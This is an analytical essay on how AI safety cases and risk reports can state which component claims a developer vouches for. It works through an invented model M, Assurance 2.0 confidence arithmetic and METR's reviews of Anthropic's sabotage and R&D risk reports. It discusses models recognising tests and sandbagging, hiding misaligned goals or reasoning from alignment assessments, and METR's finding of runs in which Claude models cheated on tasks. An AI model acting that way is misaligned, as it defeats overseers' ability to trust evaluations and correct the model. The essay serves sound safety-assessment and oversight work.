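# How AI safety cases can state which of their claims they vouch for

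## What does a developer vouch for when it says a model is safe enough?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the models' dangers. They usually conclude with a short verdict, such as that the risk of a catastrophe is low. They base this verdict on many smaller findings, including test scores, interpretations of what a model wrote during a test, and estimates of how well a safeguard would withstand an attacker. Most of these findings depend partly on specialists' judgement. The company puts its name to the whole document, and readers have to guess how far it vouches for each part.

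To vouch for a claim is to assert it as one's own and accept responsibility for having adequate grounds for it. Vouching does not guarantee that the claim is true, since a person can have good grounds and still be wrong. Publishing a claim is not enough to vouch for it, and a good deal of confusion about AI safety documents comes from assuming that a company vouches for everything it publishes.

### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

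A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began setting goals instead of checking compliance with detailed rules, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that it met those goals. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. Under the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, the argument has to show that the risk is acceptable for one particular use in one particular setting, not that the system is safe in general.

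Safety cases can become mere paperwork, a problem that a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and his co-authors, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopt them mostly because they look sensible, and that critics find little robust evidence of their effect. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that researchers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly treated the safety case as something to write at the end to justify a release. They contrast this with older industries, where engineers begin the safety case when they begin development and maintain it until the system retires.

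A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and safety judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, opens by describing itself as a report of results from a wide variety of tests before release. A few lines later, it gives an "overall conclusion" that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also combines a description of tests with a judgement, in this case that a sibling model poses very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend).

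In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall level of risk across its models and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), explains what the format adds to the company's system cards. The report covers security controls and other safeguards as well as the properties of models. It also covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, and gives an overall rating for each category of catastrophe.

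Anthropic began writing risk reports partly because test results no longer settled whether a model was safe enough. In a note on its policy, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its capability thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing reports on sabotage risk rather than relying on those assessments alone. In the first sentence of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic "argues" that the model does not pose a significant risk of sabotage, while the first sentence of the Opus 4.8 card uses "reports". Risk reports and model cards still share a lot of material, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges. But a risk report is close to a safety case in form, so a reader can fairly ask which steps of its argument the author believes.

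### From a score to a claim

A safety case's top claim is its overall conclusion. Any claim below that is a component claim, whether or not the top claim depends on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as data, test results and simulations. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. This list also needs assumptions, which are claims that a document uses without supporting them.

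Authors tend to skimp on the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for cyber risk in which a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This omission matters because the argument is where authors have to explain why a test result bears on safety, and that explanation requires most of the judgement.

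In an invented test, a developer gives a model 200 programming tasks and instructs it, in each, to slip a hidden flaw past a reviewer. The model fails all 200 times. That count is about as objective as anything in the field, and a simple statistical inference from it is also well founded. If the tasks are independent and a fair sample of the occasions that matter, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's true success rate is below about 1.5 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing every time.

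The hard part is showing that the "if" holds. The reviewer in the test may have been more alert than reviewers checking code on a busy afternoon. The model might have done better with other tools, or it may not have been trying. It may also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026), which tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, raised this last worry about Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests and audits meant to find out whether a model has bad aims. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

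Someone has to settle these doubts by reading transcripts, comparing the test with real use and making a judgement. Running the same test another 200 times would not settle any of them. As a count of failures, the score is a measurement, but when a developer uses it as evidence of safety, it becomes a judgement-laden assessment, whose result depends on expert interpretation as well as measurement.

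### Reporting, relying and vouching

A developer can do four things with the result of those 200 tasks, and published documents seldom make clear which it is doing.

A developer can report a test result by saying that the test took place and giving the score. This commits the developer to describing what happened honestly, and to very little else. For example, a company might publish an outside contractor's figure for completeness without drawing any conclusions from it.

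A developer relies on a result when it uses that result to support a further claim, and it can do this without having checked the result. If a contractor ran the tasks and the developer never examined the scoring, the developer may still use the resulting figure in its argument. It is then assuming that the figure is sound, whether or not it says so in the document.

The developer can vouch for the test result. It then takes responsibility for the claim that the model failed these tasks under fair conditions, with the software working, the scoring correct, and the model given the tools it was supposed to have. A testing team can honestly vouch for this without having a view on whether the model is safe.

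The developer can also vouch for the conclusion drawn from the result, for example that the model is unable to carry out covert sabotage. This requires different grounds, because the developer must now take responsibility for the inference from the model's results on the tasks to what it can do in the real world. The developer may also have grounds for the conclusion that don't depend on this result. A company with three other reasons to think its model incapable of sabotage could vouch for that conclusion while stating that it does not vouch for the contractor's 200 tasks.

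In its list of what a risk report must contain, Anthropic's policy puts "factual information" and "risk analyses" under separate headings, which roughly separates reporting from concluding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, answer for the conclusion. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate after internal specialists have assessed the risks and drafted the report. The procedure has no step where anyone signs for an individual claim within the assessment, but outside reviewers must state whether they disagree with any of the key claims.

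The gap matters more because readers mostly cannot check the components for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still depend largely on self-reporting. Readers who have little besides the company's word need to know which claims it vouches for.

### The case of model M

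The rest of the argument uses a simple example in which a developer wants to release a model, M, and writes a safety case with four claims.

- The top claim: releasing M carries a low risk of catastrophic sabotage.
- Claim A: M lacks the ability to carry out such sabotage.
- Claim B: M has no harmful aims.
- Claim D: the tests reflect how M behaves in use.

The letters stand for ability, benign aims and deployment. Either A or B alone would support the top claim, because a model is a low risk if it cannot commit sabotage or does not aim to do harm. (The case leaves out accidents, though a capable model might still do great damage that way.) But both A and B come from tests, so both depend on D. If M can tell a test from real work, it could underperform on the ability tests and behave well on the tests of its aims, and the developer would see the same results as from a harmless model.

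So the top claim has support as long as D holds together with at least one of A and B. The condition is about grounds. If D turns out to be false, M may still be perfectly harmless, but the developer no longer has a reason to say so. A component claim is load-bearing if removing it would leave the top claim without adequate support. D is load-bearing here. A is not, as long as B stands, and B is not, as long as A stands; take away either and the survivor becomes load-bearing. (How confident anyone should be in the top claim, given doubts about the parts, is a separate matter of probabilities.)

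The case is invented, but Anthropic's published documents contain similar claims. Its policy says that where an AI system might be in a position to sabotage the organisation using it, the argument for safety will probably combine several things. These include capability assessments showing that the model is unable to carry out irreversible sabotage, which is close to A, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage, which is close to B. D resembles one of the four numbered claims in the February risk report, that Opus 4.6 is unable to undermine its own alignment assessment. In the same report, Anthropic also considers whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could have distorted its assessment of the model's capabilities. The worry behind D therefore applies there to evidence about both capability and propensity, as it does for M.

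Real cases are more complicated than M's. Anthropic supports its version of D partly with evidence about capability, such as the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, so a claim like A helps to support a claim like D. In M's case the support runs in only one direction. Anthropic had reorganised the argument by August, and the misalignment section of that month's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims. Several of them are about whether safeguards would catch a misbehaving model, whereas M's case has no safeguards. The top claim can also change. The February report put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible", and according to a blogger's reading of the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for this kind of threat has since risen to "low".

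So much depends on D because of how developers come to know their models. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training, whereas aircraft makers work to a specification. Feakins and colleagues note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with test flights as one part of the argument. An aircraft maker therefore has reasons, independent of any test flight, to expect the thousandth flight to resemble the tenth. The developer of M has far fewer such reasons. Anthropic declines to make guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

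Suppose the developer of M is confident of A and D but uneasy about B. Its specialists looked for harmful aims and found none, but they disagree about whether their methods would catch subtle ones. A still supports the top claim. What should the developer publish?

The company could state all the claims in the same tone and conclude "low risk". Readers will then assume that it endorses every one of them, since nothing in the document suggests otherwise. If evidence against claim B turns up a few months later, they will conclude that the verdict no longer holds. The company will then have to explain that it never put much trust in B, which would be true but would sound terrible.

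The company could instead add a general disclaimer that these assessments involve expert judgement and that it does not vouch for any individual finding. This would be honest about B, but the company would also no longer be vouching for D, and without D the top claim has no support. The company would be asserting that the risk is low without vouching for any of its reasons for thinking so.

A reviewer can readily agree with a conclusion in public while doubting one of its components. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, and in the same sentence calls it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A developer would have to do this for its own claims, which is harder than doing it for someone else's. Its statement, which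 can be called a bounded statement, would vouch for the top claim and specify which component claims the developer does and does not vouch for. For M, the statement might say that the company vouches for the top claim, for A and for D, and that it reports its work on B without vouching for it. The company can leave B out because A supports the top claim without it. It could not leave out D and still vouch for the top claim on the basis of these tests, even if its specialists were uneasy about D.

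## Can the conclusion be sound when some of its parts are doubtful?

The conclusion can be sound if the argument still works without the doubtful part. M's developer could leave out B (no harmful aims) because A (no ability to commit sabotage) supported the top claim without it. Many safety arguments have only one line of support, so a company that won't vouch for a claim in it can't vouch for the conclusion either.

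### When every claim has to hold

Suppose a safety case has ten claims, the top claim depends on all of them being true, and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, meaning that whether one is true has no bearing on whether the others are, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60.

Claims in a real safety case are rarely independent. If the same test software produced the evidence for all ten, they might all fail together or not at all, in which case the probability that all ten are true would be 0.95. At the other extreme, if no two claims can fail together, their 5 per cent chances of failing add up to 50 per cent, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.50. Someone who doesn't know how the claims depend on one another can say only that the probability lies between these two limits, called Fréchet bounds.

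A developer with this sort of argument can't leave any claim out. If it declines to vouch for the seventh, the other nine don't give a reason to believe the top claim. The arithmetic can hide this, because leaving out the seventh raises the calculated confidence, to 0.63 if the other nine are independent and each at 0.95. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that cutting a branch out of an argument also raises the calculated confidence in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases. They answer that the step above the cut no longer follows from what is left, unless the branch was redundant.

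### Two routes through the same tests

In M's case, B is redundant in this sense, or close to it. Suppose routes A and B each have a 0.10 probability of failing to support the conclusion. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. The developer would then have 99 per cent confidence that at least one route supports its conclusion.

But both routes depend on D, the claim that the tests reflect how M behaves in use. Suppose D has a 0.05 probability of failing, and that its failure defeats both routes. D then accounts for half of each route's 0.10 probability of failure. When D holds, each route still has a probability of about 0.053 of failing for reasons of its own, and the probability that both fail is about 0.003. Adding this to D's 0.05 gives a probability of about 0.053 that the top claim has no support. If the original 0.10 excluded D's failures,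 the figure would be about 0.06.

The shared dependence makes the doubt five times as large as it would be if the routes were independent, and nearly all of that doubt comes from D. Adding a third route through the same tests, as good as the other two, would reduce the doubt from 0.053 to about 0.050, and further routes could not bring it below 0.05. Halving the doubt about D would reduce the total to about 0.028, so a company with the money for one more study should spend it on D.

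If the developer withdraws B, the top claim still has support from route A alone, but the developer's doubt about the claim nearly doubles, to 0.10. If it withdraws D, neither route supports the claim.

A company that withdraws a claim can honestly assert only the confidence it has without that claim. Whether the company can withdraw B and still vouch for the top claim therefore depends on how much confidence the decision needs. Suppose it had decided in advance to release M only if it was at least 92 per cent confident that its argument held. It has nearly 95 per cent confidence with B but only 90 per cent without it, so under that rule it needs B after all to vouch for the top claim.

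### Unsupported is different from false

These figures are probabilities that the argument fails, not that M is dangerous. Inferring danger from the failure of an argument for safety is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If it rained, the street is wet, but a night without rain doesn't prove that the street is dry, since someone may have washed it. An outside reviewer can therefore reject a developer's reasons and still accept its conclusion.

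Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. When a premise turns out to be false, the claim that relied on it becomes unsupported.

A company shouldn't take too much comfort from this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate the overall risk by multiplying the risk if the argument is right by the probability that it is right, then adding the risk without the argument multiplied by the probability that it is wrong. Suppose the risk of catastrophic sabotage is 1 in 10,000 if M's argument is right, and an expert without the argument would estimate it at 1 in 100. If the argument has a 0.053 probability of being wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,600. If the developer withdraws B, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 900.

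Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, even though, on these numbers, M would have only a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the argument failed. A verdict of "very low risk" can therefore depend more on how much the company trusts its argument than on the argument's risk estimate.

### The preface paradox

A company that publishes hundreds of pages might say that nobody gets everything right, and that it should be able to admit this without retracting anything. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a puzzle about such admissions, the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her carefully written book, but apologises in the preface for the errors that remain, because she knows that careful authors make mistakes. She has good grounds for believing each statement and equally good grounds for believing that at least one of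 them is false, but these beliefs can't all be true.

If a book contains 300 independent statements and its author is 99 per cent sure of each, the probability that they are all true is about 5 per cent. She should expect a mistake somewhere, even though she has no particular reason to withdraw any one statement.

In the preface paradox, a historian stands by each statement in her book but admits that a few are probably wrong. A developer can take the same position on the several hundred findings in a long system card. This is reasonable when no overall conclusion depends on every statement being true, as with the dates in a history of Venice. But if the top claim of a safety case needs all 300 of its statements to be true, a developer that expects at least one to be wrong should not vouch for the top claim on the basis of those statements.

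The paradox also doesn't cover doubt about a particular claim. The preface writer doesn't know where her mistake is. If she suspected page 212, readers would expect her to check it or mention it. The developer of M knows that its specialists are uneasy about B, so a general statement that people make mistakes would be true but would hide what the company knows.

### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers have long tried to strengthen their cases by supporting the same conclusion in separate ways, which they call "legs". Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood wrote in 2003 about how diverse legs affect confidence that a system is dependable. In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright analysed an idealised example that combined testing with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software against its specification. They modelled the example as a Bayesian network, a diagram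 that shows which uncertain things depend on which others, with probabilities attached.

Bloomfield and Rushby adapt that example to show how pieces of evidence can share a weakness. Programmers write the software from a specification, and testers use the same specification to build the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the software may be wrong and the oracle may approve it anyway. D creates the same difficulty for M, since a single hidden fault can undermine several pieces of evidence that look separate. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in their network, but working through it showed them that much depended on the oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct.

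When legs are independent, they raise confidence a lot. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. Multiplying them leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. The same calculation gave 0.01 for M's two routes before D was taken into account.

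The argument also depends on the two methods being diverse enough. Assurance 2.0 puts conditions of this kind into a side-claim, a statement that has to hold for the step in the argument to work. If the developer is 90 per cent confident in this side-claim, its overall confidence drops to about 89.5 per cent, below the original figure for testing alone. Independence also matters more when confidence in each method is low. For two methods at 49 per cent, multiplying the doubts gives 74 per cent confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent, depending on how far the doubts overlap.

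Bloomfield and Rushby argue that each leg removes some of the worries about the conclusion, and that the conclusion follows only when both legs are sound. They reject the idea that a reader who dislikes one leg can use the other instead. If this view were applied to M, the developer could not keep B in its argument while doubting B.

I think this objection makes the right demand, but it doesn't rule out a bounded statement. If A and D settle every serious worry about sabotage, the developer can delete B and show that the argument is still complete. If it can't show this, the argument depends on B and the developer isn't entitled to disown it. The developer therefore has to check the argument with B deleted, because giving B a low probability isn't enough.

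### How Assurance 2.0 assesses confidence

Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers check whether the argument is logically sound before they consider probability. An argument is sound if, at every step, the claims below and any side-claim together guarantee the claim above. This standard requires reviewers to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

They also look for defeaters, which are specific objections to a claim or a step. Until someone has investigated a defeater, everything above it in the argument counts as unsupported. If the objection is wrong, it no longer counts against the argument. If it is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

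In M's case, if nobody answered the objection that the model can recognise its tests, D would be unsupported, and so would A, B and the top claim. The earlier arithmetic would still give nearly 95 per cent, which is one reason to check the logic before calculating anything.

Assurance 2.0 also separates "something measured" from "something useful". In the invented test from M's developer, the measured claim is that the model failed all 200 sabotage tasks, and the useful claim is that it can't carry out covert sabotage. To judge how well a result supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures, including one that came out of codebreaking in the Second World War. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

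log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

A model that can't commit sabotage would almost certainly fail all 200 tasks, so the ratio's numerator is about 1. Suppose a capable model that took the tasks at face value would fail them all with probability 0.01. The ratio is then 100 and its base-10 logarithm is 2, which is strong evidence. Suppose instead that a capable model would probably recognise the test and underperform, failing every task with probability 0.8. The ratio then falls to 1.25 and its logarithm to about 0.1, so the same score is nearly worthless as evidence.

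The same reasoning explains why repeating a test adds so little. New evidence helps most when, given what the developer already knows, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Another 200 failures on similar tasks would be expected even if the claim were false.

Assurance 2.0 puts a probability on the argument only after all this. Bloomfield and Rushby originally suggested either multiplying the confidences of the subclaims or adding up their doubts. In a note of August 2025, they stopped recommending either method for general use because the figures for the top claim always came out very low and hardly reflected the argument's structure. The newer method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims relate to one another. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's example, in which three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

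| How the three subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Subtract the total doubt from 1 (a worst case) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Multiply 0.90 by the conditional confidences, 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the worries | Take the average | 0.85 |
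| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each tackles the same worries in an independent way | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

With the same three starting figures, the conclusion can be almost certain or only slightly more likely than not. A developer that published its confidence in every component claim, without explaining how the claims depend on one another, would tell readers very little about the conclusion.

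### A cyber-misuse case with numbers

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older version of Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. They worked through one fragment of it, a claim that the developer can detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This needs three things to go right:

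- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises its safety case within five days of detection.
- It takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds.

The illustrative example assumes that the evidence gave these subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Each subclaim also had a side-claim, for instance that a drill of the shutdown procedure was representative of real conditions. A seventh component stated that the three activities would follow one another without delay. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven components gave a confidence of about 0.2 in the seven-day claim. Subtracting the sum of their doubts from 1 gave a number below zero, which was rounded up to zero.

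They then asked what it would take to reach 95 per cent. If all seven components are equally strong, each needs about 99.3 per cent confidence. One of the seven is a forecast that executives would switch off a commercial product within a day, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3 per cent sure of that. The full safety case would have many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

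A crude method isn't the main reason these figures are low. When Bloomfield and Rushby revisited the example with their newer method, they found that multiplication was exactly right for it, because each subclaim assumes the earlier ones hold. Better inputs would give a better answer, but the argument has only one line of reasoning, and every step in it has to hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

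Barrett and colleagues also tried getting the probabilities with the Delphi method, which collects forecasts from a panel of experts over several rounds and shows the panel the results of each round. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel gave seven of the eight objections to the cyber-misuse case a 62 to 73 per cent probability of being correct. It gave 19 per cent to the other objection, that models scheme and get round their fine-tuning.

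Repeated runs gave similar answers, which the paper counts in the method's favour. But fifty instances of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting site. This is some evidence that the panel can forecast public events, but it doesn't show that the panel can judge objections to a safety case.

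### What the numbers are worth

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA wrote the best-known criticism of such calculations. They reviewed 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, changed some of the inputs in the proposals' own examples, and showed that every method could produce implausible results.

In one example, a claim rests on 19 subclaims with confidence 0.95 and one with confidence 0.05. A simple average still gives about 0.90, although the weak subclaim might be the one that matters. In another example, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 89 to 86 per cent, so the result barely reflected whether the engineers had identified the right hazards.

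Rushby (2017) attributed these failures to methods that treat a safety case as a collection of evidence without considering its logic. Assurance 2.0 is supposed to avoid the problem by checking the logic first. A reviewer would reject an argument with a subclaim at 0.05 before anyone took an average. In the hazard example, the newer method multiplies by confidence in the list, so an almost worthless list would reduce the result to almost zero. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas, like most, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many.

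This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the judgement that an argument is sound. Engineers may be able to make that judgement for an aircraft control system, since they know how the system works. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that nobody knows exactly how AI components work, and they recommend treating these components as untrusted black boxes with external checks. M's case relies on claims about the model itself, so it might never pass the logical test that has to come before the probabilities.

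People who work on safety cases are mostly sceptical too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a single number. One alternative is to count objections, so that a case that has resolved six of its eight known objections scores "6 out of 8". This avoids false precision, but it gives a trivial objection the same weight as a fatal one.

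Describing probability in words also causes problems. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the decision to go ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example to support using numbers, and give the Challenger disaster as a counterexample. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of this uncertainty.

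Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using the calculations to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. The revised *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) still treats logic and the search for objections as the main tests. The figures for M are made up, but they are useful for this kind of comparison. They don't show that M's developer has 94.7 per cent confidence in anything. But for any plausible set of inputs in which both routes run through D, the doubt about the conclusion is at least as great as the doubt about D, and the developer can know this before choosing any probabilities.

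## Can reviewers endorse a conclusion without endorsing the argument for it?

Reviewers can endorse a conclusion without endorsing the argument for it. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026, and in at least four of them it agreed with the company about the level of risk but disputed part of the reasoning. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models. METR had different grounds for confidence in each review, so its agreement meant something different each time.

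### Hidden reasoning in Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. They examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Their three general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The claim about reliability resembles A in the case of model M (no ability to commit sabotage), and the claim about goals resembles B (no harmful aims).

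For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and sample data from earlier alignment assessments. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to be critical and asked whether the company could confirm each one. It wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time the review was published.

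The checklist revealed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

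Anthropic and METR mainly disagreed about what the evaluations could reveal. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to hide a deceptive motive, because it would have to work out how to do so without any written reasoning. METR replied that a model might not need to work this out. It could hide a motive by something like instinct, and could learn to recognise a test in the same way. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the possibility that evaluation awareness had distorted its alignment assessment.

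METR graded each major claim on how good the reasoning was, how adequate the information was, and how far METR itself agreed. It agreed with the conclusion and the claim about reliability, and "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims. The dispute had slightly reduced its confidence, but it still considered hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. In M's terms, METR had doubts about B and D and relied more on A.

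The exact level of risk that METR endorsed is less clear. METR calls the risk "low" in the executive summary of its review and "very low" in the body. The difference matters because Anthropic later treated these as two different ratings.

METR also complained that readers couldn't tell how much each source of evidence mattered. It wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently or turned out to be wrong. This is close to asking Anthropic to list the claims its conclusion depends on.

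In their reply, Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR and with Anthropic's internal reviewers, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus. Many objections had already led to revisions. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

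### Quiet weeks with Opus 4.6

The next review, published in March 2026, covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, including five passages it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. It also kept the right to veto publication. The table gives the main verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

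| Anthropic's claim | METR's agreement | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agree | Sufficient |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
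| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree | Significant issues |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Significant issues |

METR agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether the tests would have caught a model that was hiding such goals. For three of the eight routes to catastrophe, METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was small, because the argument for each relied on that assessment.

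Some of that doubt came from METR's own testing. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

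METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. So METR had doubts about the evidence for claims like A as well as claims like B, and was less comfortable than it had been with Opus 4 relying on one to make up for the other.

Part of METR's confidence in the conclusion came from outside the argument it reviewed. In the summary of its review, METR (2026) called several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities.

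A few weeks of use without a visible incident are good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often and isn't far more capable than its developer thought, since at least one of its many users would probably have noticed. They are poor evidence against a model that waits for a rare opportunity, because it would have looked harmless during those weeks. If a dangerous model had an even chance of causing a visible incident in that time, the lack of one would be only twice as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one.

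Anthropic revised its report during this review too, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. METR published a review of each version and recommended its review of the version it first received, so readers can see the argument before METR helped repair it.

### A survey that couldn't support "very low"

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. By May 2026, METR had endorsed this conclusion but called the report's evidence for it inadequate, in the summary of its original review (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

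Anthropic based its case mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company shared the questions, and METR found several problems:

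- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent and someone who thought it was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box.
- The title and introduction told employees that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
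- Anthropic followed up by direct message only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but a conversation may still push people towards the reassuring answer.
- Sixteen is a small sample.
- METR doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their own work. In its randomised trial of 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually slowed them down by 19 per cent.

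Anthropic also miscounted. Eleven of the 16 employees initially answered "unlikely", three thought the replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. After following up, the company reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five who hadn't said "unlikely" had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

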